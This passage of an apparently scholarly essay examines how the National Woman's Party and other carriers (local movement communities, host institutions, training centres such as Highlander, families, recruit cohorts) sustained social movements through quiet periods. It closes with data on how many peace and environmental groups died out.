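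Krimmel tested the old story by comparing the amendment's supporters with the ERA's. She found that the coalition of Republicans and southern Democrats behind the amendment was consistent with earlier patterns of support for the ERA, and concluded that most of its supporters genuinely preferred the Act with "sex" in it. Concern about the effect on women was an important reason, alongside any wish to weaken organised labour. But she warned against treating support for women's rights at work as support for women's rights in general.

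### How much the lobbying explains

Krimmel's result fits Freeman's argument that the party's long campaign for the ERA had made Congress more receptive to the amendment. She thinks the party's yearly visits to members of Congress taught many of them about sex discrimination and gave the party a network of sympathisers, so that in 1964 they treated the amendment as a substitute for the ERA. After forty years, the party had apparently persuaded a majority of Congress, though not two-thirds. *How the Most Important U.S. Civil Rights Law Came to Include Women* goes further and calls the party's contacts decisive.

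The pattern could look the same if the lobbying had made no difference. Republicans and southern Democrats voted together on many issues in these years. Both were wary of trade unions and government regulation, and the ERA threatened labour laws that the unions defended. They could have supported the ERA and the 1964 amendment for those reasons without being lobbied. Comparing congressmen whom the party had lobbied heavily with similar ones it had left alone would test this, but nobody can do so because members voted by walking past two tellers, who counted them without taking names. The only evidence of who supported the amendment comes from Griffiths, one of the tellers, who told an interviewer in 1979 that most of the supporters were southerners and Republicans.

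The party's role in starting the effort is much easier to establish. Freeman clearly credits the party with the initiative, and Smith mentioned its letter a month before the vote, which supports her account. Later recollections are less helpful. Griffiths and the party each claimed the credit, although the party gave a little of it to the Republican congresswomen. May remembered that she and Edith Green had asked Smith to introduce the amendment, but Green was the only congresswoman who spoke against it.

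Once the bill reached the Senate, other organisations did much of the lobbying. The National Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs joined the campaign with 150,000 members and chapters in every state. Marguerite Rawalt, a government lawyer and former president of the federation, wrote to members across the country and told them whom to contact and what to say. She also asked Pauli Murray, a Black lawyer, for a memorandum, which supporters sent to President Johnson and key senators. When Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to remove the amendment, federation members in his home state of Illinois flooded him with telegrams. The National Woman's Party contributed one ally, Senator Margaret Chase Smith, who persuaded her Republican colleagues to vote against him.

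Freeman gives the civil rights movement more credit than any of these lobbyists, because without it there would have been no Civil Rights Act to amend. She points to the Equal Pay Act of 1963, a fairly mild law that took two years of organised lobbying and three sets of hearings, and covered only 61 per cent of women workers. Congress was therefore very unlikely to pass a separate law against sex discrimination in employment, especially one with its own federal agency. The party noticed a bill that other people had brought most of the way to passage, and had a sponsor ready. It could do this only because it had survived and still had people who knew Congress, but it could not have created the opportunity.

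### The President's Commission

Taylor's claim about the President's Commission is harder to defend. Esther Peterson, a former AFL-CIO lobbyist whom Kennedy had put in charge of the Labor Department's Women's Bureau, proposed the commission. She wanted to stop the ERA. According to Freeman, she argued that a commission would end "the present troublesome and futile agitation over the ERA", and also hoped that it would produce an alternative programme to improve women's position. Kennedy created it by executive order in December 1961, which avoided the party's lobbyists in Congress. Rawalt was the only member he appointed who supported the ERA.

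Cobble's *Lost Visions of Equality* traces the idea of a commission back fourteen years, to the Women's Status Bill of 1947, which a coalition of labour and women's groups put forward as an alternative to the ERA. The bill proposed a commission to review laws affecting women case by case, so that Congress could remove the harmful ones and keep those that helped. Peterson and Katherine Ellickson, a union researcher, were the most vocal advocates of a commission, and Ellickson became executive secretary of the one Kennedy set up.

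*Survival in the Doldrums* credits the agitation of the women's rights movement with an important role in establishing the Commission. Freeman's evidence suggests this is true, but because the party's persistence gave its opponents a reason to want an official body that would make the ERA unnecessary. If the party had closed in 1950, Peterson would have had one less motive, but she would still have wanted a programme for working women and might have proposed the same Commission to get it. Taylor's description of the party's role as "crucial" is therefore misleading, since the party contributed mainly as the opponent that the Commission was meant to counter.

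The Commission did help prepare the way for Title VII, though not on purpose. Its report came out in October 1963, and the government distributed more than 83,000 copies within a year. Freeman includes this publicity among the reasons the House was not voting in ignorance in February 1964. But the Commission had also concluded that sex discrimination was different enough from race discrimination to need separate treatment, and the bill's managers quoted this view in the House to argue against Smith's amendment.

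### From Title VII to NOW

Title VII led to NOW largely because the government neglected its ban on sex discrimination. The Act created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to handle complaints, and the agency's executive director dismissed the ban as a "fluke" that was "conceived out of wedlock". Yet about a third of the charges filed in the first year alleged sex discrimination, according to the EEOC. Woodward's *Making Rights Work* describes how the agency routinely delayed and denied these claims, and how activists formed NOW in response to make it enforce the law. The strongest connection between the party and the revival is that the party started the effort to add "sex" to the law, and NOW's initial goal was to get that law enforced. But nobody in the party had planned for the agency's indifference, which did as much as the amendment to bring NOW about.

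Taylor also noted, citing Betty Friedan's account, that four of the ten people who signed NOW's original statement of purpose were members of the National Woman's Party. The party had only 1,400 general members in 1952, so it would probably have supplied none of the signers if they had come from women's organisations in proportion to each organisation's size. The overlap is too large to be a coincidence, but it does not show that the party made these women activists. A woman with strong views on legal equality might have joined every organisation that shared them, and would then have helped to found NOW whether or not the party existed. It would be useful to know when the four joined the party and what else all ten belonged to.

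The ten signers were also only a small part of NOW. NOW (2014) counts about 300 charter members by October 1966, 30 of whom attended the organising conference that month. The organisation's first officers had varied backgrounds. Friedan, the president, had once been a labour reporter. The executive vice-president, Aileen Hernandez, had announced she was resigning from the EEOC, and the secretary-treasurer, Caroline Davis, had run the women's department of the United Auto Workers since 1948.

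NOW also did not inherit the party's way of organising. NOW's *Statement of Purpose* (1966) is written on behalf of "men and women" and calls for a new movement as part of a worldwide revolution of human rights. That language is closer to the civil rights movement's than to the party's idea of itself as an "elect body". NOW's founders also took up all aspects of women's lives, whereas the party had insisted on one amendment for over forty years.

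They eventually took up that amendment too. Griffiths used a petition to force the ERA out of committee in 1970, and the House passed it that August by 352 votes to 15. Freeman records that the Senate passed it in March 1972 without the kind of rider that had spoiled it in the 1950s. Title VII had made passage easier. Federal courts ruled that it overrode state labour laws that applied only to women, which removed the main reason other women's organisations had opposed the ERA. *How and Why Was Feminist Legal Strategy Transformed, 1960-1973?* adds that Title VII began to free the ERA from its entanglement with racial segregation. The party had stubbornly protected the demand until the conditions that made it unpopular had gone.

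Taylor also points to symbols that the core passed on. In the 1970s activists and scholars used Belmont House for celebrations, lodging and meetings about the ERA, and Alice Paul, who had caused many quarrels, became a model of feminist commitment. Both developments came too late to explain why the movement revived, though they may have strengthened it afterward.

### The women outside the party

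If most of the women who pressed for change in these years were outside the party, "abeyance" may describe one organisation and not the movement. Cobble makes this case in *The Other Women's Movement*. She argues that the women she calls labour feminists were the dominant wing of feminism in the years when the party is said to have kept it alive. They wanted to end the disadvantages women suffered because of their sex, and saw trade unions as the best way to do it. By the early 1950s about three million women belonged to unions, up from 800,000 in 1940. Labour feminists introduced an equal pay bill in Congress every year from 1945 until 1963, and helped to pass equal pay laws in about 18 states.

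The labour feminists and the party hindered each other. The labour feminists wanted equal pay for "comparable" work, which would have raised wages in jobs that mostly women did. St George, who sympathised with the party, persuaded the House in 1962 to replace "comparable" with "equal", so that the law covered only women who did the same work as men. Myra Wolfgang, who organised hotel and restaurant workers in Detroit and considered herself a feminist, lobbied against the ERA until 1972. When she debated Friedan in 1970, each called the other an "Aunt Tom".

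Black women were prominent among the labour feminists. Addie Wyatt started work at a Chicago meatpacking plant in 1941. By the early 1950s her union branch, whose members were mostly white men, had elected her vice-president, and in 1954 she joined the union's national staff. Others worked mainly through the civil rights movement, which was growing while the party shrank. Murray, a lawyer, looked for a legal route to women's equality in the Fourteenth Amendment, which already promised all citizens equal protection of the law. She thought this would link women's rights to Black civil rights without sacrificing protective labour laws. Miriam Holden, a party member, privately accused her of leading an NAACP conspiracy to hijack the ERA, and worried that connecting the two causes would lose the party the support of segregationists such as Senator Strom Thurmond. Even so, Murray's memorandum helped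 defend the party's own amendment in the Senate.

Rupp and Taylor concede much of this. They call the movement they studied "elite-sustained", and *Survival in the Doldrums* describes it as small, exclusive, often highly conservative, and remote from Black, labour and socialist movements. Its members were too socially alike to mount a broad challenge on behalf of women. Most of the people in a mass revival therefore had to come from elsewhere, even if the party gave them a law and a demand.

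Cobble's critics doubt that unions supported feminism as much as she suggests. In Boris's *Roundtable on Dorothy Sue Cobble's The Other Women's Movement* (2005), the historian Alice Kessler-Harris was not convinced that the aims of labour feminists ever became central to union leaders, and pointed to the many women who filed complaints with the EEOC against their own unions. Cobble replied that unions were as likely to take the women's side as the employer's. Eric Arnesen asked how many ordinary members shared the labour feminists' views. This is a good question, because not all of the three million women in unions were feminists. It would be fairer to compare the few dozen union officers and staff whom Cobble names with the party's 200 active members. The labour feminists would still have had an advantage, since they worked inside large organisations with money, lobbyists and members who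 voted.

Their alliance did not last until the revival either. By early 1966, months before NOW's organising conference, it had broken up over protective labour laws, Title VII and the ERA. Leaders of the United Auto Workers' women's department then joined middle-class women in founding NOW, while others kept opposing the ERA. In interviews in the late 1970s, some labour feminists wrongly remembered having long supported the ERA. This is a reason to be cautious about recollections, including those of party members, of who kept feminism alive.

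Whether the women's movement was in abeyance depends partly on who is counted as a member. If it consisted of people who called themselves feminists and supported the ERA, it had shrunk to a small core by 1950. If it also included women who organised against sex discrimination by other means, it had more members and more influence than before the war. Support for the ERA is a poor test of membership because not all of the amendment's supporters were feminists, as DeWolf told Law and History Review. The wider definition fits the events of the 1960s better. The National Woman's Party was in abeyance, but women outside it had remained active, and they designed the Commission, led the letter-writing to the Senate and held several of NOW's first offices.

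### What would have happened without the party

If the party had closed in 1950, Smith would not have received its letter in January 1964, and the other national women's organisations had declined to ask for the amendment. Griffiths might have proposed it herself, but she thought Smith's sponsorship was worth a hundred votes. Another member might also have tried. In 1950 Dwight Rogers, a Florida Democrat, had added "sex" to a weak employment bill without opposition, and Freeman found no definite evidence that the party had prompted him. Even so, without the party the House would probably have left women out of Title VII in 1964. The party's role in that amendment is the best-supported link between the surviving core and later events, and the next link, from the EEOC's neglect of the law to the founding of NOW, is nearly as strong. The party's survival is also the most likely reason the revived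 movement had a constitutional amendment ready to adopt.

It is much less certain that the revival depended on any of this. Davis, Murray and Rawalt already had grievances, contacts and experience that owed little or nothing to the party's leadership, and the civil rights movement had shown what protest could achieve. Women's movements also grew in Australia and West Germany in the 1970s, though neither country had a National Woman's Party. Those movements may have followed the American example, which weakens the comparison, but they still make it hard to argue that feminism needed Belmont House to return.

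No existing evidence can show whether an American revival without the party would have come later, grown more slowly or chosen different aims. It might have pursued Murray's approach through the Fourteenth Amendment, or the labour feminists' demand for equal pay for comparable work. Four of NOW's founders had belonged to the party, but nobody can observe what they would have done if they had never joined. Taylor also found this overlap mainly in the liberal branch of the revived movement, so it leaves the origins of the other branches largely unexplained. Researchers chose this case knowing that feminism had revived, so it cannot show how often a surviving core makes a difference.

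## What can carry a movement besides a central organisation?

Movements have also survived quiet periods through local networks, host institutions, training centres, families and successive cohorts of recruits. Taylor's model of one exclusive, centralised organisation holding a few loyal members together describes none of these well. These alternatives also preserve different things. A family can pass on beliefs without passing on campaigning skills, which a training centre can teach even to people who will never meet again.

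### A movement community in a college town

Staggenborg (1998), in *Social movement communities and cycles of protest*, studied the women's movement in Bloomington, Indiana, from the late 1960s to the 1990s. She interviewed 38 past and present activists and drew on newspapers, feminist newsletters and her own observation. Bloomington had about 90,000 residents, some 30,000 of them students. People moved away so often that organisations were hard to maintain, so the town was a good place to study what else could keep a movement going.

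Her answer was the "social movement community", a term she adapted from the sociologist Steven Buechler. It covers all the people and groups that share a movement's goals and work towards them, including movement organisations, activists who belong to no organisation, sympathetic staff in established institutions, and cultural groups such as choirs and bookshops.

Bloomington's organisations did not last. Bloomington Women's Liberation attracted several hundred people after 1969 but had dissolved by the mid-1970s. A women's centre on Park Street closed in 1975 when the owner sold the house. The local NOW chapter, founded in 1972, died out in 1976, revived a few years later, dissolved in 1996 and revived again in 1997.

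The people often outlasted these groups, as the state campaign for the ERA shows. Indiana's legislature rejected the amendment in March 1973. Activists who had lobbied the legislators decided that they could not change those legislators' minds and would have to replace them. They worked through the Democratic Party and a loose ERA coalition to elect candidates who promised to vote for the amendment, and Indiana ratified it in 1977, the year after the NOW chapter collapsed. Staggenborg credits a network of activists, with no single organisation in the lead. But the Democrats also won their first legislative majority of the decade, and Bloomington's feminists can have contributed only a small part of that.

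After the national ERA campaign failed in 1982, the local movement entered a quiet period. Many lesbian feminists turned to cultural activities, including an annual women's music festival, writers' groups and softball teams. Liberal Democrats returned to the League of Women Voters and their party's women's club. Friendships and shared events kept people in touch, so when anti-abortion protesters threatened the Planned Parenthood clinic in the early 1990s, several participants in the cultural groups volunteered to escort its patients.

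These activities lasted partly because they were enjoyable. Political work exhausts people, and Staggenborg suggests a festival lets them recover. A woman who led a campaign against rape in the late 1970s recalled being "on fire for three or four years" and then suddenly tired. A movement will probably lose people like her if it offers them only more committee meetings.

Why people were committed also mattered. Staggenborg draws on Paul Lichterman, who distinguished activists who act for an existing community, such as a church or neighbourhood, from those whose politics are a form of personal expression. Community-based groups tend to be steadier, but their members may return to ordinary church or neighbourhood life when the crisis ends. Personally committed activists argue more about procedure and can break up a group, but they often go on to join another. Most of Bloomington's feminists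 were of this kind, so the movement could lose an organisation and keep its members. They might also move to another cause, as some did when they joined the peace movement.

The community's great weakness after the early 1980s was that it had no centre. Newcomers could not easily find it, and its campaigns were short. In the autumn of 1991 more than a hundred students came to early meetings of an abortion rights group, Reclaim Our Reproductive Rights. The group was very active for about a year, then shrank as its leaders graduated and Bill Clinton's election made the threat seem less urgent. A feminist bookshop came closest to being a centre, but only for lesbian feminists, and some newcomers felt unwelcome there. Even a dispersed movement can depend heavily on one person. The shop's manager knew everyone and acted as an informal counsellor. She left town in 1992, her successor did not take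 on that role, and the shop later closed.

Cultural groups may also become less political. *The Transformation of the U.S. Feminist Movement, 1910-2005*, an analysis of 4,900 articles from six feminist periodicals, found that the movement generally became more individual and less political in the hostile climates of the 1920s and 1980s. Staggenborg's findings are more encouraging, since Bloomington's festival organisers still went on marches. Her study shows that a community could keep feminists in touch and occasionally active, but it ended before any large national revival, so it can't show whether the community could have shaped one.

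### Host institutions

Bloomington's most durable feminist bodies were parts of larger institutions. Indiana University set up an Office for Women's Affairs in 1972 and a women's studies programme in 1973. Middle Way House, a local social agency, originally focused on drug and alcohol problems. In 1981 it opened a shelter for abused women together with members of a feminist group whose own shelter had closed after little more than a year. In 1988 it took over a rape crisis service from a collective with a core of about eight women. Each of them had typically covered at least one 24-hour shift a week. The collective gave up control because its members thought the service needed a more permanent home, and several stayed on as staff or board members.

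The university also gave outsiders a way to find the movement. When organisers from a national group, the Fund for a Feminist Majority, were looking for feminist students, they contacted the women's studies programme. Staff there referred them to the Dean for Women's Affairs, who knew some students just forming a group. About ten of those students became the core of a campaign against laws requiring parental consent for abortions. Without the dean, the organisers might have concluded that Bloomington had no feminist students to recruit. The Office and Middle Way House also kept the annual Take Back the Night march going in years when no movement organisation could run it.

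Each host limited what activists could do. Planned Parenthood was cautious about politics because it was already under attack, and Middle Way House existed mainly to provide services. The political work of the Office for Women's Affairs depended partly on who was dean and how much freedom she gave her staff. Labour feminists faced similar constraints in American unions.

Activists sometimes have to build the organisations that shelter them, as members of the LCR, the French far-left party, helped to do. Johsua names the SUD unions, the housing association DAL and the unemployment campaign AC! as outlets for LCR members. The first SUD union dates from the end of the 1980s, DAL from 1990 and AC! from 1993, so none of them could have sheltered anyone through most of the 1980s. LCR members such as Christophe Aguiton helped to found some of these bodies, using experience from older unions and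 campaigns.

This makes the case more impressive in one respect, because the activists had kept enough skill to start new organisations before the big protests of 1995. They stayed in practice by working on immediate problems such as evictions and unemployment. A party member who helped organise an occupation in 1991 had recent experience in 1995, whereas many of the women at Belmont House had learned their tactics before 1920. The case is weaker as evidence about shelter, because the hosts were partly an early sign of the revival they are supposed to explain.

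Johsua's account also concentrates on the activists who remained available. Only a count of all the members who moved into unions and associations in the 1980s would show how many simply became trade unionists.

### Training centres

In *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), the sociologist Aldon Morris described organisations he called movement halfway houses. They have no mass following and are only partly integrated into the surrounding society, because their members are trying to change it. They can offer other activists experienced trainers, workshops, outside contacts and knowledge of earlier campaigns.

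One of his examples is the Highlander Folk School, which Myles Horton and Don West founded in rural Tennessee in 1932. It trained union organisers in its early years and shifted its focus to fighting racial segregation in the 1950s. Black and white participants lived and ate together at its workshops, which broke southern custom. They discussed problems in their own towns and then went home to work on them. Unlike the National Woman's Party, which needed to keep its members, Highlander could let its students leave, so it needed only a small staff and a supply of people worth teaching.

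Highlander's citizenship schools spread a skill in this way. Black adults in the South often had to pass a literacy test to vote. Esau Jenkins, a community leader on Johns Island in South Carolina, asked Highlander for help, and in 1957 he, Septima Clark and Bernice Robinson started a class there that taught reading through voter registration forms and other everyday documents. Highlander then trained more teachers, who opened classes elsewhere. Tennessee closed Highlander and took its property in 1961, but by then the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organisation, was taking over the programme, and the method survived because enough people outside Highlander already knew it.

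Highlander also passed on something like an identity through song, which needs little organisation to preserve. Striking tobacco workers from Charleston brought a version of "We Shall Overcome" to the school in the 1940s, and Guy Carawan, its music director, taught the song to student protesters in 1960.

The training's effect on any one activist is harder to judge. Rosa Parks attended a Highlander workshop in the summer of 1955, a few months before her arrest on a Montgomery bus, and later spoke warmly of it. But she had already been an officer of the local NAACP branch for more than a decade. By some recollections, she told the other participants that she did not expect Black people in Montgomery to unite. Highlander may have strengthened her resolve, but she did not leave with a plan for a boycott.

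The training that preceded the Nashville sit-ins of 1960 is more clearly connected to what followed. James Lawson, a Methodist minister who had studied Gandhi's methods in India, ran workshops in which students practised responding to insults and blows without hitting back. He worked for the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation that Morris also counts as a halfway house. Earlier research on how Gandhi's methods reached the United States had emphasised books and discussion among activists and theologians. Cornfield (2021), in *Making of a Movement*, argues that this gives too little weight to Lawson, a "bridge leader" who linked three generations of activists. Lawson adapted the ideas, tested them and used them as parts of one plan. If Cornfield is right, the quality of the teacher may matter more than the existence of a school, and a movement that loses its few good teachers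 might gain little from keeping its classrooms and manuals.

Training centres cannot produce mass participation by themselves. Morris attributed it mainly to Black churches and to local organisations such as the Montgomery Improvement Association, which had members, meeting places and a way to raise money. Without such groups nearby, a training centre would have trained organisers who had no one to mobilise.

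### Families

Families can carry a movement when its beliefs are too unpopular to express safely outside the home. In *Dissenting families and social movement abeyance*, Veugelers (2011) documented how Italian parents passed neo-fascist "frames", or interpretations of what is wrong and who is to blame, to their children after 1945. He interviewed activists who had belonged to the neo-fascist movement between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, and concluded that families had preserved the potential for a later mobilisation. The timing is consistent with this, since children born around the end of the war were reaching adulthood when the movement grew.

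Faust studied this process more closely through anthropological fieldwork with two sons of Fascist veterans. Both sons were active in neo-fascist groups outside parliament during the Years of Lead, the period of political violence that began in Italy in the late 1960s. Families like theirs present the father as both a hero and a victim. A child who accepts this story inherits a grievance and a reason to defend his father. Public condemnation of fascism may even strengthen his belief in the story, because giving it up would mean siding with outsiders against his family.

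Parents can preserve a strong collective identity by passing it on to their children. This costs very little because they need no office, journal or membership fees, and the police cannot easily stop conversations at home. But families teach few tactics and reach few outsiders, and a child takes about twenty years to become an adult activist.

The evidence also comes from interviews with children who became activists, so it cannot show how many children of Fascists rejected their parents' views or lost interest in politics. Families also had help from a party, the Italian Social Movement, which former Fascists founded in 1946 and which held seats in parliament throughout the period. A son who heard about the war at home could find the same story, a youth section and comrades in the party, so it is uncertain how much of the revival families explain.

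Postwar fascists also passed on memory and political identity outside the family. *Fascism Reimagined*, a collection covering several European countries, includes commemorations and editorial networks among the ways they did this. Pasieka (2022), in *Tomorrow belongs to us*, describes an annual march through Milan to the house of Sergio Ramelli, a young neo-fascist who died in 1975 after communist militants attacked him. Hundreds of far-right activists took part in April 2019. Someone with no fascist relatives can join the march, learn whom the movement mourns and whom it considers an enemy, and make friends there.

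*Political legacies of wartime resistance* (2023) argues that local communities passed down anti-fascist sentiment in the parts of Italy that saw armed resistance between 1943 and 1945. A town can teach newcomers' children about the resistance along with the children of local families, so it depends less on the loyalty of particular families.

### Successive cohorts of recruits

Carriers such as families and veterans' circles try to pass a movement on unchanged, but Nancy Whittier's (1995) study of radical feminism in Columbus, Ohio, suggests that a movement can also last by changing as new people join. Whittier used organisational documents and interviews with longtime and younger feminists to follow the movement in groups such as Women Against Rape and the Fan the Flames Bookstore. She found striking differences between the generations, and conflict as well as cooperation.

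Her 1997 article *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements*, which covers Columbus from 1969 to 1992, turns this into a general model. People who enter a movement together form a collective identity that reflects conditions inside and outside the movement at the time, and they largely keep it. Later entrants form a different identity because they meet different conditions. The movement therefore changes as newer cohorts replace older ones, even if hardly any members change their minds.

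Suppose a group of 100 people loses a tenth of its members at random each year and replaces them with recruits. After ten years, about 35 of the original members would remain. They could still teach the newcomers how to run a meeting or a crisis line, but they could no longer outvote them on what feminism meant. If the group had recruited nobody, those 35 would have kept full control of a much smaller organisation. That is roughly what happened to the National Woman's Party, which protected the ERA from reinterpretation while its membership aged.

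Cohorts can pass on skills and contacts only if they meet. In the late 1980s, student feminists in Bloomington considered becoming a caucus of the local NOW chapter, but they did not want the baggage of a dying organisation and founded the Women's Student Union instead. Even so, their adviser was the woman who had been "on fire" about rape a decade earlier and later became director of the university's Office for Women's Affairs. A host institution had kept her in a job where students would meet her after her own generation's organisations had gone.

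Whittier uses Columbus to illustrate her propositions, so the study does not test them. Belonging to the same generation also explains only part of how people organise. Milkman (2017) compared four movements of American Millennials, including Black Lives Matter and protests against sexual assault. All four reflected the generation's historical experience, but they differed in who led them and how they organised. The main limit is that cohorts can carry a movement only if it has a steady supply of recruits, and a movement in deep abeyance may have hardly any. Columbus and Bloomington both had large universities, which brought in thousands of young people each year whether or not feminism was popular.

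### Free spaces

Researchers have often called settings like these "free spaces". Sara Evans and Harry Boyte popularised the term in *Free Spaces* (1986), which describes places between private life and large institutions where ordinary people can talk openly, learn public skills and come to see themselves as able to act together. More generally, a free space is a small setting outside the direct control of powerful groups. A Black church in Alabama, a women's centre in Indiana and a school in the Tennessee hills could all qualify.

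Francesca Polletta objected in a 1999 article that the term "free spaces" merges networks with different effects, and she sorted them by the ties between their members. "Transmovement" networks, such as Highlander and the National Woman's Party, have far-reaching ties to activists elsewhere and are good at spotting opportunities and supplying leaders or tactics. "Indigenous" networks, such as southern Black churches, have dense local ties. They can bring out large numbers of people who trust one another, but they are less likely to notice an opportunity far away. Members of "prefigurative" groups try to live by the principles they want for society by treating one another as equals. Many women's liberation groups did this, which helped them develop new identities and demands, though such groups are often hard to sustain.

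Her distinctions explain much that the general term hides. The National Woman's Party had contacts throughout Congress and recognised its chance to add "sex" to the Civil Rights Act, but it could never have organised mass demonstrations. Montgomery's churches could keep thousands of people off the buses for a year. A researcher who calls both of them free spaces cannot predict from that term which result to expect.

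Polletta also doubted that a protected place is enough to explain protest. Many Black churches had halls, congregations and some independence from white control for decades before they joined a mass movement. What people said there and whom they were connected to had to change first. Her own scheme is limited because she drew it largely from well-known movements whose outcomes she already knew. One setting can also fit two of her descriptions. Bloomington's Park Street centre gave women both a place to develop new ideas about themselves and dense local friendships.

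### Two quiet periods in Turkey

The same movement may depend on different carriers at different times. Women in Istanbul founded the Turkish Women's Union in 1924, after the authorities refused to let them form a political party. The government gave women the vote in national elections in 1934. In 1935 the union hosted an international women's congress and then dissolved itself, saying that women had achieved equality. Historians generally think the ruling party encouraged the dissolution, since the party was bringing independent associations under its control.

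For several decades afterwards, the official view was that the republic had already emancipated women. Women's associations continued, but many defended the state's reforms and did not challenge men's authority at home. The state had absorbed the cause much as the institutions Mizruchi described absorbed dissidents. Some of the women who started an independent feminist movement in the 1980s came from universities and from left-wing groups that the army had suppressed after its coup of September 1980. Many knew little about their predecessors. No living network had passed on the earlier movement's history, but historians such as Serpil Çakır later recovered much of it from Ottoman women's magazines.

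The new feminists marched against domestic violence in Istanbul in 1987 and ran several other public campaigns. Street protest became less prominent in the 1990s, but this time activists had founded institutions. A women's library and the Purple Roof shelter foundation opened in Istanbul in 1990, and universities began to set up women's studies centres. When parliament rewrote the civil code in 2001 and the penal code in 2004, experienced women's organisations had detailed demands ready and won many of them.

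The comparison is imperfect because the first quiet period lasted more than four times as long as the second, and Turkey's candidacy for the European Union gave women's organisations an unusual political opportunity after 1999. "Abeyance" may also be the wrong word for the 1990s, because Kurdish and Islamist women were becoming more active in those years. Still, the two periods would have looked similar in a count of feminist demonstrations. A young woman in Istanbul looking for an independent feminist group could have gone to the library in 1995, but would have struggled to find a group in 1950.

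### When dispersal is safer

The table compares the carriers by what each preserved in these cases. The judgements about families and cohorts are the least certain.

| Carrier | Network of activists | Goals and tactics | Collective identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central organisation (National Woman's Party) | Small and close | One precise demand; ageing tactics | Strong, but closed to newcomers |
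| Movement community (Bloomington) | Broad and loose | Enough for short campaigns | Strong within groups, weaker between them |
| Host institutions (LCR, Bloomington) | Good while activists keep their posts | Skills stay in use; goals may bend to the host's | Depends on ties outside the host |
| Training centre (Highlander) | Wide but thin | Strong | Some, through songs and shared experience |
| Families (Italian neo-fascists) | Weak outside the home | A worldview, few tactics | Strong |
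| Successive cohorts (Columbus) | Renewed while recruits arrive | Adapted by each cohort | Stable within a cohort, changing overall |

A movement is safer with dispersed carriers when the main danger is a single blow, such as action by a hostile government, the loss of a building, a leader's departure or a bitter split. After Tennessee closed Highlander, the citizenship teachers still knew what they had learned. Dispersal also suits a movement whose aim is broad enough to survive some local reinterpretation and whose supporters can act in many places without instructions.

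A central organisation works better when a movement must keep the exact meaning of its demand or act within days. A scattered movement might well have accepted the Hayden rider, which would have defeated much of the purpose of the Equal Rights Amendment, because no one would have had the authority to refuse it. A central organisation is also more realistic for a movement with only a few dozen active members, who cannot staff a school, a journal and a lobby at once.

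Dispersal protects a movement only if its carriers can fail separately and can replace one another. If five carriers each have an even chance of lasting twenty years, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 97 per cent. If they all rely on the same donor, who might lose interest, that chance may be no better than 50 per cent. And if one carrier holds only the contacts, another only the skills and a third only the identity, the chance that all three survive is about 12 per cent, even if their fates are independent. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile. The LCR's members kept up contacts and political ideas in the party as well as in their unions and associations.

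## When do small cores die out, or survive without effect?

Most studies of abeyance cannot show how often a core fails, because they start with a movement that revived and trace it backwards. They therefore leave out cores whose movements never revived. For example, a historian explaining the feminism of the 1960s will look for its predecessors and find the National Woman's Party.

This bias can mislead even when every history is accurate. Suppose 100 movements lose their following, and 50 keep a core for thirty years. Twenty revive, ten with a core and ten without. The chance of revival is one in five either way, so keeping a core makes no difference. But anyone who studies only the ten revivals that had a core will find veterans at the founding meetings and old demands in the new programmes, and may conclude that the veterans brought the movements back.

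Zeller (2020), in *Rethinking demobilisation*, objects to theories of movement decline on similar grounds. Case studies are detailed, but one or a few cannot represent the rest. *Movement Emergence and Success* avoids this problem by taking 20 American communities facing projects that required a federal environmental review and finding out how many developed an opposition movement. A community where nobody protested counted as much as one with a famous campaign. To study abeyance in the same way, researchers would need to list a movement's groups while it was still large and follow each one.

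### How many peace groups died

The closest thing to such a list comes from the American peace movement, which grew very quickly in the early 1980s around the demand for a nuclear weapons freeze but was shrinking by the second half of the decade. The *Grassroots Peace Directory*, which a private foundation compiled with help from informants around the country, listed 8,800 groups in 1986 and 7,700 in 1987. Mary Anna Colwell sent a questionnaire to every eligible group in it with a budget of at least $30,000, and to a random 5 per cent of the others. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, describe how a team tried to find the 411 respondents to this 1988 survey again in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

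The team confirmed that 57 of the 411 groups had closed or stopped working for peace. It presumed that 33 more were defunct because the post office returned letters sent to them and nobody could reach them by telephone. Those 90 groups were 22 per cent of the respondents, but the loss across the movement was greater because smaller groups disappeared more often and Colwell had sampled only one in twenty of them. By subtraction, 39 of the 272 larger groups had gone (14 per cent), compared with 51 of the 139 smaller ones (37 per cent). Weighting the sample to match the directory puts the loss at about 35 per cent in four years.

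Even this may be too low, because groups that can complete a long questionnaire are probably healthier than those that can't. More than half of the small groups in the original sample never answered, and when a researcher telephoned some of them, he found that several no longer existed.

If these rates continued for twenty years, about 46 per cent of the larger groups and 10 per cent of the smaller ones would survive. The weakest groups tend to die out first, so the death rate would probably fall over time. Still, a small group that lasts for decades, as the National Woman's Party did, is likely to be unusual.

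Small groups also die out when their movement is not collapsing. *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim, 2012) followed 177 environmental groups and found that 35, or 20 per cent, had become inactive within seven years. The loss was 28 per cent among all-volunteer groups and 14 per cent among those with paid staff. The volunteer groups therefore died out at nearly 5 per cent a year, compared with about 11 per cent for the small peace groups. The comparison is rough because the two studies define small groups differently and cover different causes, but it suggests that a movement's decline can double the normal death rate of its groups.

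### Which groups died

Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used the peace surveys in a 1995 article on how the groups that died differed from those that survived. According to Colwell and Bond's summary, groups across the movement were more likely to die if they were small, lacked legitimacy or were in "adolescence", the age at which an organisation's first supply of money and enthusiasm runs out. Two-thirds of the small groups and almost half of the larger ones were less than seven years old in 1988, so many reached this age just as the public was losing interest.

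Other predictors depended on the kind of group. Small local groups died out when they lacked a minimum of resources and formal structure. Legitimacy and the organisation's own capacity to act mattered more for larger local groups. National organisations did better if they worked on a broad range of peace issues and avoided public ties that damaged their reputation.

Paid staff did not clearly help groups survive. Kim reports that Edwards and Marullo found, contrary to their expectations, that small local groups with a moderate degree of professionalisation died out more often than those run only by volunteers. One possible reason is that volunteers can let a group idle for a year and then restart it, while an employee needs to be paid every month. Two other studies that Kim cites, on poor people's organisations and on women's and ethnic organisations, found no clear link between having paid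 staff and dying out. In Kim's own data, the advantage of groups with paid staff disappeared once the analysis accounted for other traits.

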